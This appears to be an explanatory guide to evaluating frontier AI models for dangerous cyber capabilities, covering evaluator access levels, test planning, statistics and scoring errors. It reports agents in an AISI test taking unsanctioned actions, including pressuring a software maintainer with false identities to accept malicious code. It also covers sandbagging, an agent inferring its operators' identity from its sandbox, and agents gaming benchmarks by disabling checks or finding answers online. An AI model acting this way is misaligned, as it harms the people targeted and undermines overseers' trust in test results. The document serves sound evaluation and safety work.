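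To imitate the criminal group, the evaluator needs at least one person with the group's skills to build the scaffold and study the failures. The evaluator should test the model without safeguards, because ten professionals with months to work may well find a jailbreak or switch to an open-weight model. A separate safeguard test should measure how long a jailbreak would take them.

The evaluator can rarely match the group's spending on every task, because the group can concentrate on one victim. Giving each of 100 tasks 10,000 runs would cost $10 million. It is cheaper to make a few attempts at every task and then many at the handful that most resemble the expected target.

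A test on an ordinary budget cannot match the effort of the state in this example, which spends twice the US centre's entire annual allocation on the model alone. An evaluator can still try retraining, the technique that most separates a state from a novice, and should treat the resulting score as a lower bound.

### Why open or stolen weights call for further training

A developer can block accounts, screen requests and strengthen refusals after release only if it keeps the model on its own servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can avoid these controls, train the refusals away and keep improving the model for years. A test of an open-weight model with its refusals in place therefore measures a barrier that users can remove. The same is true of a closed model if the actor under study might steal its weights.

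Retraining can strengthen a model's skills as well as remove its refusals, for example by showing the model many successful intrusions with a tool it handles badly. An evaluator who tests only a version without refusals will miss that improvement. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider the ability to fine-tune especially valuable when later users can modify the model, either because its weights are open or because customers can fine-tune a closed model through an online service.

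The training data should also match what the actor could obtain. If the evaluator trains the model on expert material that a criminal group could not get, the score shows what a better-supplied attacker could do. Novices can use models that others have retrained, so once someone skilled publishes a retrained version of an open-weight model, a test of what novices can do should include that version.

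### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels combine how much of the model's workings evaluators can see and change, how much the developer tells them, and how long they have. Without early access, evaluators have to test the public product, where safeguards can hide what the model can do and rate limits can prevent them from completing enough runs.

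Access Level 1 (AL1) is "black-box" access, in which evaluators can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internal computations. It still offers far more than a normal account. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, along with snapshots of the model from different points in training. Evaluators can switch the classifiers off and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which helps them tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. Prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts all work at this level. The main risk for the developer is misuse, because a dishonest evaluator could use the helpful-only version in a real cyberattack.

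AL2, or "grey-box" access, adds the ability to fine-tune the model on data the evaluators choose, without the developer filtering it. Evaluators can also change how the model selects tokens, see how the classifiers respond, and read log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an estimate from ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, whereas the log-probabilities give the figure after one query. Log-probabilities work best for short, direct answers. In a long agent run, success depends on thousands of tokens and on the replies of other software, so evaluators still have to repeat the run.

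At this level the developer also risks exposing trade secrets, because an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture. Leaked training data or ways around the safeguards could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, and cite cases in which developers had already allowed fine-tuning, control over sampling or a view of log-probabilities. Because these were separate cases, they show that each part is feasible but not that any developer has offered all of AL2.

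AL3, or "white-box" access, lets evaluators read and alter activations (the values inside the model as it processes text) and use gradients, which show how a change in the model's weights would change its output. They can also fine-tune the model towards an objective they define. With this access, they can search for abilities that no prompt has brought out, or train a probe (a small program that looks for patterns in the activations) to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But the evidence that white-box methods find more comes from open models. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried such access on a closed model by January 2026.

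AL3 also carries the greatest risk to the developer, since an evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators a controlled interface, or by having evaluators work on site. They can also use secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of hardware that protect both sides' data, but these require every party to be online at once.

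The three levels also differ in what the developer discloses. At AL1, the developer provides the system prompt, a list of the product's tools and permissions, and brief statements about its own test results. For instance, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. The developer discloses the design of its own scaffold only at AL3, but a test of the finished product seems to require it at a lower level. An evaluator who must guess the scaffold's design may test something much weaker than what customers will use, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest.

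Time limits what evaluators can do with any of this access. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Deeper access can partly compensate for a short test, because log-probabilities reduce the number of samples needed, but evaluators also need time to use it. A longer test gives the developer more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

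The access request should also cover rate limits. A thousand runs of 50 million tokens each would use 50 billion tokens. At a limit of one million tokens a minute, they would take almost 35 days, even running continuously. An evaluator who discovers this halfway through will have to cut the token budget per run or the number of attempts, and either could lower the score.

### What the US centre receives

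The US centre's arrangements with developers began with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The terms NIST announced in May 2026 also allow the centre to retest models after release and carry out joint research. The centre receives models with weakened safeguards, which would meet an important part of AL1. But developers supply these models "frequently", not always, so anyone relying on a particular result should check which version the centre tested.

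The announcement does not mention fine-tuning, access to the model's internal workings or the length of a test, so it does not establish whether the centre could imitate an actor who retrains a model. The evidence on access for testing safeguards is firmer. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both the US centre and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, along with documented vulnerabilities and the scores the classifiers produced. The evaluators used that access to find weaknesses in the safeguards, and a developer that grants it has not necessarily agreed to similar access for capability tests.

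The agreements do help with expertise. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. In classified settings, these specialists could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or targets. They could not type that information into a commercial service.

In March 2026 the centre also began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to protect confidential material during tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If these methods become practical, they could weaken developers' main argument against deeper access.

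### What the EU code asks for

The EU has published its expectations for elicitation in the safety and security chapter of its code. The European Commission says providers can rely on the chapter to comply with the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for risks from the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 commits signatories to elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. Their techniques must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix lists test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples.

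The appendix also requires signatories, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios and to match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools. A developer may therefore need to test a model both as an attacker would use it and as customers will. The European Commission cites this part of the appendix as one place where the code covers a model's use in agents.

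These conditions don't specify token budgets or attacker profiles. A developer that plans only for novice attackers can match them with modest effort, so the quality of the test depends heavily on the scenario it chooses. Reports of individual techniques also can't establish whether the testing matched the relevant attacker. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the requirement, and it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests among their practices. A flexible limit may still be far below what the relevant attacker could afford.

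Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Teams must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software faults or refusals that artificially lower the score. They must also get the model version with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", access to activations and gradients. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to outside evaluators and bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. In principle, this lets an institute keep its test questions from the developer.

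Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the code, although they caution that best practice may not be enough to comply. That minimum looks too low when the relevant attacker can retrain the model, because outside evaluators have to match the developer's own standard of elicitation and AL1 does not let them fine-tune. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement about which level is appropriate.

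### Spending a small budget

Few evaluators can afford everything on these lists. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice for those who cannot, written by the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). INESIA recommends first identifying what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what they do next. If no plausible result would change the decision, the money is better spent on another test. Otherwise, evaluators should start with light tests to see whether anything justifies a closer look, and state the limitations in their report.

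Suppose an institute has $1,000 for tokens and one week to advise a ministry on a new open-weight model. The ministry will warn small water companies now if the model can break into a typical small network without expert help. Otherwise, it will wait for a full evaluation. The institute can begin with 20 relevant tasks, three attempts at each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which costs $30 at the same token price as before.

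If the model breaks in and the transcripts show that it did not cheat, the ministry has its answer and little reason to pay for a more precise score. If the model fails, the institute can choose the ten most relevant tasks and make five attempts at each with 50 million tokens, for $500. It would do better to spend the remaining $470 on a different scaffold than on more runs with the same one, because a fault in the first scaffold could have caused every failure.

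Light tests are much better at detecting a worrying capability than at ruling one out, because a model's failure may only mean that the evaluator tried too little. The Network treats it as an open question whether less resource-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice. They are easier to defend when the evaluator will follow up a worrying result than when a reassuring result will end the inquiry.

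In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include frontier developers, describes how developers also move from simpler tests to more demanding ones. They first check whether a new model scores consistently below an older one that they already consider safe. If it does not, they can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that novices lack and would need for an attack, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding step is an uplift study, in which novices work through a simulation of much of the attack. The Forum notes that in practice developers often run these steps in parallel or repeat them.

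A small institute can stop at the least demanding step that settles its decision, as long as it reports where it stopped. If every attempt in the water company example failed, the institute could report that the model did not break in with two scaffolds, at most 50 million tokens per attempt and no further training. It could not tell the ministry that the water companies are safe from the model, because the weights are public and a criminal group could retrain it.

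## Running an elicitation experiment step by step

A few cheap runs may be enough for an institute that only needs to know whether a model can break into one small network. If other people will rely on the score, the institute also has to show its method. Evaluators who keep adjusting a setup until the score rises can easily mistake a lucky result for a better setup.

Three public bodies have written procedures for running an elicitation experiment. The AI Security Institute summarised its protocol in July 2025 as a checklist for its own researchers. NIST drafted AI 800-2 for anyone who runs automated benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science drew on both for its July 2026 best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is written for outside evaluators. That guidance still linked to NIST's first public draft,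 so anyone who cites AI 800-2 should say which version they used.

The three differ most on agents. AISI's checklist covers how to build a scaffold. The Network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, although the Network expects many of its practices to apply to them. It refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR for the design of scaffolds and sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent can run code). Most tests of dangerous cyber abilities now use agents, so an evaluator in that field needs more than the Network's guidance.

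### Writing the plan before testing the model

The Network regards preregistration as best practice. Before starting work on the model, evaluators write down their experiments, have colleagues review and approve them, and draft the results report. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, also requires preregistration and borrows from practice in psychology, data mining and software testing. AISI's checklist includes choosing a specific type of analysis.

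A hypothetical institute has 100 private cyber tasks and wants to know what share of such tasks a new model can solve with a command line, no safeguards and 10 million tokens per attempt. In its plan, the institute commits to allowing one attempt per task, checking each flag with a program, and comparing a tuned setup with a plain one on the same tasks.

Without a plan, the institute could make five attempts at each task and decide afterwards how to count them. If the model solved 40 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt and 60 per cent of them at least once in five attempts, both figures would be correct, and the institute could publish whichever it preferred.

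Evaluators learn what needs fixing from the early runs, so they can't plan every prompt in advance. But the plan can set the staff hours and tokens available for tuning, the settings staff may change, and the rule for choosing the final setup.

The plan should also divide the tasks. The Network considers tuning a setup on the same tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends a three-way split and refers readers to AISI's protocol. An exploratory set of two to five tasks is for trying things by hand. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, is for developing the setup. An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, is only for the final score. The institute therefore puts 4 tasks in the exploratory set, 71 in the tuning set and 25 in the evaluation set.

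AISI's protocol also covers data leakage and differences between the tuning tasks and the final evaluation tasks. Two tasks that rely on the same flaw in the same program belong in the same set, because staff who tune on one have in effect practised for the other. If most of the cryptography tasks ended up in the evaluation set, a drop in score might come from the subject rather than the setup. The institute can avoid this by drawing tasks at random within each subject.

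Staff who tune the setup should not look at the evaluation set, so the institute asks a colleague not involved in tuning to check that the tasks are solvable and their instructions are correct.

### Securing the environment

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber test on 28 July 2026. The test compared an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

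In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Open internet access can therefore also spoil the measurement, since pass@k and most error calculations assume that runs are independent.

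AISI found several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also overstepped the rules in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so staff learned of the problem from general security monitoring, days after the first of these actions.

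OpenAI lists AISI's case among several in which its models reached the public internet during outside organisations' cyber tests. It points out that the reduced safeguards in those tests did not reflect ordinary use.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work. It now has tighter controls on internet access, which staff have to justify for each test. It monitors runs as they happen so it can flag or block actions outside the task. It has also reassessed how it designs its tests and their environments, and added checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

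Two weeks later, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes several that an evaluator can apply before a test. The agent should have only the access its task requires and run on machines that the evaluator uses once. Its network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses. The agencies also want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

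Each of these restrictions can lower a score. Real attackers have internet access, and an agent that cannot download a tool or read about a recently published flaw may fail a task that it would solve if an attacker were using it. Evaluators can keep much of the benefit of internet access by installing common tools in advance and allowing downloads from a short list of addresses, but they have to guess what the agent will need. When they tighten access, they should retest an older model under the new rules. Otherwise, they might conclude from the next model's score that progress has slowed when only the test has changed.

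Evaluators can make a closed environment more realistic if they spend more time building it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But Zero Energy had no human defenders, real users or cloud services. AISI had also intended the agents to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. The result is strong evidence about what these models can do inside an unmonitored network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could get past a competent security team.

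Evaluators can use agents to look for such faults before the test. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. In another exercise, published in April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. A leak like this is a security problem, and it could also reveal to a model that it is being tested.

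### Establishing a baseline and running a pilot

The baseline is the score from a plain setup, and the institute will measure every later change against it. If staff choose too weak a baseline, almost any change will look like a success. For example, if the prompt does not explain how to submit a flag, the model might score zero, and staff would then credit the first sensible prompt with everything the model can do.

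METR also advises evaluators to run their whole procedure on a familiar model and check whether it produces a reasonable score. The Network suggests comparing early results from the exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. A provider may have compressed the model's weights too far or formatted its inputs incorrectly. A set of two to five tasks can reveal only a large fault of this kind, so an evaluator who suspects a smaller one should also run a public benchmark with known scores.

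The institute begins its pilot by running the plain setup on the four exploratory tasks. Staff check that the tools work, that the grading program accepts a correct flag and that the system saves a full transcript. They also check what each run costs. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A cap of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of those runs. The price was about $2.30 per million tokens, more than ten times the 20 cents in the earlier examples, so an institute that budgeted at the lower price would soon run out of money.

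Once the pilot runs properly, the institute tests the plain setup on the 71 tuning tasks. The model solves 28 of them.

### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

Staff know from the score that 43 tuning tasks failed, but they have to read the transcripts to learn why. In its 2024 guidelines, METR sorted failures into three categories by how easily more elicitation could fix them.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Treatment during tuning | Treatment in the final test |
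|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to the model's underlying ability, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | A bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix, and no certainty that more elicitation would help | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to reduce such failures | Leave it as a failure |
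| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task that may cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the main types without fitting the setup to particular tasks, or choose to treat them as spurious | Leave it as a failure after a reasonable attempt during tuning, or treat it as spurious |

Refusals on ethical grounds count as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning will probably remove them. Other failures are harder to classify. METR suggests that an attentive person should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure without special knowledge of the task, and that the mistake should recur in the same direction. If an agent always gives up with most of its budget left, a reminder may be enough to fix the problem. If it sometimes stops too early and sometimes spends far too long on a hopeless approach, it is bad at judging how many tokens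 an approach will take, which METR counts as a real failure.

An apparent bug can also be a tradeoff. If the agent's browser fails to display a website, an engineer can write a special rule for that site, but cannot write one for every site that other tasks might need.

METR also proposes a rule for when to stop tuning. Evaluators first fix all the spurious failures. They can then stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. In the summary of its checklist, AISI sets no such limit and tells researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. Few outside evaluators have the resources to do that, so METR's rule is more practical for them.

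METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as it described. In its 2026 guidance, the Network asks evaluators to categorise failures systematically so they can track patterns, but it does not adopt METR's categories.

A failure's category can also change as techniques improve. METR's examples of real failures included difficulty compressing a long task's history to fit the context window. Compaction now handles much of that, and it was one of the two features behind OpenAI's large gains on ARC-AGI-3. A team that relied on METR's original examples might therefore not try to fix a failure that a standard scaffold feature could now fix.

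METR and the Network also differ on what evaluators may do after the final test starts. METR lets them repair spurious failures on the evaluation set. The Network reserves that set for the final score, but accepts that faults may require rerunning part of a test and asks evaluators to document any such decision. Evaluators can satisfy both by repairing only faults that would have affected any model, applying each repair to the baseline as well, and reporting the score before and after.

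Counting a failed run as a success is much harder to defend. A refusal at the second command is no evidence that the agent could have carried out the next fifty. METR was mainly worried about underestimates and warned evaluators not to use their discretion to lower a score, but an evaluator who wants to publish a striking result could use the same discretion to raise it. METR's proposal that a third party review the transcripts would help with both problems. In a test of ordinary performance, the evaluator should not repair refusals, since customers will encounter them too.

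Reading every transcript takes time, so evaluators increasingly use software to help. After its July incident, AISI searched all 122 runs with automated scans and had experts analyse them by hand. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. The Network recommends testing such scanners against human labels on a representative sample. If a scanner misses half the refusals, staff may spend days improving prompts without realising that the model was refusing the task.

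### Changing one thing at a time

The log of changes that the Network asks for can show the effect of each one only if evaluators test them separately. The institute's log might look like this:

| Change | Reason found in the transcripts | Tuning tasks solved (of 71) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 28 | |
| Return the full output of each command | The scaffold cut long outputs short | 35 | Keep |
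| Show the remaining token budget | The agent submitted unchecked answers with most of its budget left | 39 | Keep |
| Ask for a written plan first | The agent spent too long on unpromising attacks | 38 | Discard |
| Add a file for notes | The agent forgot passwords it had already found | 43 | Keep |

If staff had made all four changes at once, they would have seen one large improvement and kept the written plan, which uses tokens on every task and apparently does nothing. They also would not have learned that the largest gain came from fixing a fault in their own scaffold.

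Some changes only work together. For example, an agent may ignore a notes file without an instruction in the prompt to use it, so staff should test the file and the instruction as a single change. Before settling on a setup, they can also remove each part in turn to see whether it still helps, since a later change may have made it unnecessary.

A difference of one task in 71 is too small to show that the written plan did harm. A model's answers vary between runs even at temperature zero, partly because of how the provider's servers group requests. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, two identical runs will have different outcomes half the time. The institute can still base its tuning decisions on weak evidence, because it will test the finished setup on tasks it did not use for tuning.

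### Freezing the setup and running the evaluation set once

When tuning ends, staff save the exact setup and stop changing it. The Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompts and settings, and the identifier of the exact code they ran. It also recommends numbering versions of the evaluation, so a reader can tell whether two scores came from the same test. The record should include the grading method, because a more lenient grader could raise the score without any change in the model. Evaluators should also label each run as debugging, tuning or final, so nobody mistakes a debugging or tuning score for a final result.

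The institute then runs the plain setup and the tuned one on the 25 evaluation tasks, once each. It runs them at about the same time because the provider might alter the model between runs that are weeks apart. The plain setup solves 10 tasks. The tuned one solves 14, including five that the plain setup failed, but fails one that the plain setup solved.

Running the evaluation set only once with the tuned setup prevents an upward bias in the score. Suppose the institute had tried five tuned setups on the evaluation set, each with a 50 per cent chance of solving each task. If it reported only the best score, that score would average about 62 per cent. The extra 12 points would be luck and would probably disappear on a new set of tasks.

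An evaluator who plans several attempts per task also needs a rule for when to stop. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running attempts where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The evaluator should write the stopping rule into the plan, because someone who stops as soon as the score looks good tends to report a score that is too high.

### How much 25 tasks can show

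The tuned setup solved 14 of the 25 tasks, or 56 per cent. If those tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly plus or minus 19 points, so the model might solve anywhere from about 37 to 75 per cent of such tasks.

The baseline's interval is equally wide, from about 21 to 59 per cent. The two intervals overlap, but comparing the setups task by task is better because both faced the same tasks. On 19 of the 25 tasks, both setups succeeded or both failed, so those tasks don't help to show which is better. Of the other six, the tuned setup alone succeeded on five and the baseline alone succeeded on one.

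If tuning had made no difference, each of those six tasks would have been as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like six tosses of a coin. Six tosses have 64 possible sequences. Seven of them contain at least five heads and another seven contain at least five tails, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided is 14/64, or about 0.22. This is the p-value of an exact paired test. By the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05, the institute has not shown that tuning helped.

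The experiment also does not show that tuning was useless. The best estimate is a gain of 16 points, but the set is too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. With 25 tasks and one attempt at each, the smallest net gain that could meet the usual standard for statistical significance is six tasks gained and none lost.

A larger evaluation set would have helped a great deal. With 50 evaluation tasks and the same rates of gain and loss, tuning would gain ten tasks and lose two, for a p-value of about 0.04. The institute could have had 50 evaluation tasks by keeping only 46 for tuning. A fault that affected one task in ten would almost certainly still have turned up among those 46.

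That split would depart from the Network's percentages, but the Network calls them a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. It also recommends a power analysis, which estimates before the test how many tasks an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size. An institute with few tasks should do this calculation before dividing them, because staff cannot move a task into the evaluation set after tuning on it.

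Repeated attempts reduce a different kind of error, the random variation between runs. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 12 of the 25 tasks, and always solves or always fails the rest. Two runs with the same setup would differ on about six tasks, as many as changed in the institute's test. Several attempts at each task with both setups would average out much of that variation, but the institute would still have only 25 tasks from which to judge how the model would do on others.

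NIST has studied a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, in AI 800-3, its publication on the statistics of benchmark scores. These can estimate the AI models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Using data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, NIST found that in many cases they estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An institute with one model and 25 tasks has much less data and would probably gain more from writing new tasks.

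How much this uncertainty matters depends on the question. If the institute wants to tell others that its notes file improves models' performance on cyber tasks, it needs stronger evidence. The ministry that was worried about water companies needed only one genuine break-in, whether it came from tuning or luck.

The tuning set cannot settle the question, although the increase there, from 28 to 43 tasks solved, looks much more convincing. Staff kept each change because it raised that score, so some of the increase may be luck or overfitting. The tuned setup solved 61 per cent of the tuning tasks and 56 per cent of the evaluation tasks. With so few tasks, this gap does not indicate serious overfitting, but it does not rule out a moderate amount.

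### Keeping the failed attempts

AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, in a consistent format, so that colleagues don't repeat work that has already failed. The Network asks evaluators to document which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration, so that outsiders can judge whether the model had a fair test.

A discarded change may also be worth trying again. AISI warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so the written plan that did nothing for this model might help the next one. AISI also hopes to use elicitation experiments for forecasting, on the theory that what a model can do today only with extensive help may indicate what later models can do. Evaluators can test that theory only if they keep the results from both the plain and the more elaborate setups.

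The number of failed attempts also affects how much a reader should trust the successful ones. The institute tried four changes and kept three. If it had tried forty and kept three, a few would probably have raised the tuning score by chance. A reader who saw only the final setup could not tell how many changes had been tried.

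## Errors that make a score too low or too high

The institute's score in the last example had an interval of about 19 percentage points either side. That interval covers only chance, such as which tasks fell into the evaluation set. It does not cover a missing program, which lowers the score, or a leaked answer, which raises it, and running more tasks does not correct either error. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agent transcripts, compared them with reports from METR, UK AISI, the US centre and others, and found errors in both directions.

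| Error | Effect on the score | Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Too low | Safeguards are still active | The agent declines, or gives up early and calls the task unsolvable | Get a version without safeguards and rerun |
| Broken or missing tools | Too low | A fault in the scaffold or the test machine | "Command not found", or the same failed call again and again | Repair the fault and rerun every model |
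| Degraded copy of the model | Too low | The provider compressed the weights or formats inputs wrongly | Garbled text, or a public benchmark score well below the developer's | Run the same tasks through the developer's own service |
| Budget runs out | Too low | The cap on tokens or time is too tight | Many runs end at the cap while still making progress | Raise the cap |
| Sandbagging | Too low | The model holds back | Reasoning about failing on purpose, or a large jump after very little training | Train the model on a few correct examples |
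| Tuning on the evaluation set | Too high | Staff fitted the setup to the final tasks | The score drops on new tasks | Keep the sets apart |
| Answers seen in training | Too high | Public tasks and solutions entered the training data | A much higher score on public tasks than on similar private ones | Use private or newly written tasks |
| Loopholes in the task | Too high | The task allows a route its designer did not intend | Success in very few steps, or by an unexpected method | Close the loophole and rerun |
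| Faulty automated grading | Either | The grader is too strict, too lenient or broken | People who mark the same answers disagree with it | Correct the grader and rescore |

### Scores that are too low

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which the model declines the task, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. A grading program scores both as failures, and soft refusals are easy to overlook.

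In some of the studies that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors accounted for more than half of all failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10 per cent. A failure caused by a missing program is spurious in METR's terms, but an agent that keeps writing commands with faulty syntax may be bad at using the tool.

The benchmark, the scaffold and the provider may also each add instructions, and these can conflict. For example, an agent may receive one instruction to abstain when unsure and another that it must answer. Developers also train models to work with the developers' own tools, which can lower the models' scores in an open-source scaffold. Evaluators can find such problems by reading the complete input that the model received, but this is difficult when three organisations each wrote part of it.

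A degraded copy of a model usually scores lower across many subjects, whereas a refusal or a missing tool affects particular kinds of task. An evaluator who sees a broad drop should therefore check the provider before drawing conclusions about the model. Tight time limits can also distort comparisons. When timeouts interrupt many runs, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy.

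Graders can also mark correct work as wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16 per cent too low on HCAST, a set of METR's software tasks. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce published research results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which made Claude Opus 4.5's score 17 per cent too low.

Their own case study found a larger error in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Task errors and ambiguities had lowered frontier agents' results by nearly 50 per cent on a strict measure that counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Requiring five successes magnifies small faults. If the simulated customer made a mistake in one conversation out of ten, even a perfect agent would pass all five attempts only 59 per cent of the time.

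### Scores that are too high

Tuning on the evaluation set is the easiest score-raising error to prevent, because the evaluator decides how to divide the tasks. Answers seen in training are harder to deal with, since outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. They can compare a model's scores on public and private tasks, but a gap may only mean that the private tasks are harder. Testing an older model, trained before the public tasks appeared, helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the older model scores 40 per cent on the public tasks and 38 per cent on the private ones, while a new model scores 80 and 50, the new model has probably seen some of the answers.

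Using tasks published after the model's release does not solve the problem if the agent can look up the answers during the test, as CAISI (the US centre's name at the time) pointed out. On a benchmark built from real software faults, for example, the fix may already be online.

Lenient grading is common in tests of software skills because a program can check whether code passes a set of tests but not whether it is good. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench. The grader worked as designed, so the score is wrong only if a reader takes it to mean that the agent can do a maintainer's job.

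### The US centre's study of cheating

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, November 2025) reports the results of a search through the US centre's past transcripts. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. An agent can cheat in this sense without breaking any rule in its prompt. Hamin and Edelman call it solution contamination when an agent obtains the answer, and grader gaming when an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

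| Benchmark | What the agents did | Cases found | Share of all runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 security exercises) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: three; o3: one | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software faults) | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | o3: two | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair | o4-mini: five | 0.2% |
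| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 known vulnerabilities) | Produced the required effect without using the vulnerability | Several, by Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

In one SWE-bench case, o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a software check that failed under certain conditions, but it disabled the check instead. In a CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o's task was to make a server hang by exploiting a specific flaw. It overloaded the server with data instead, and the scoring program recorded a success because it tested only whether the server had stopped responding.

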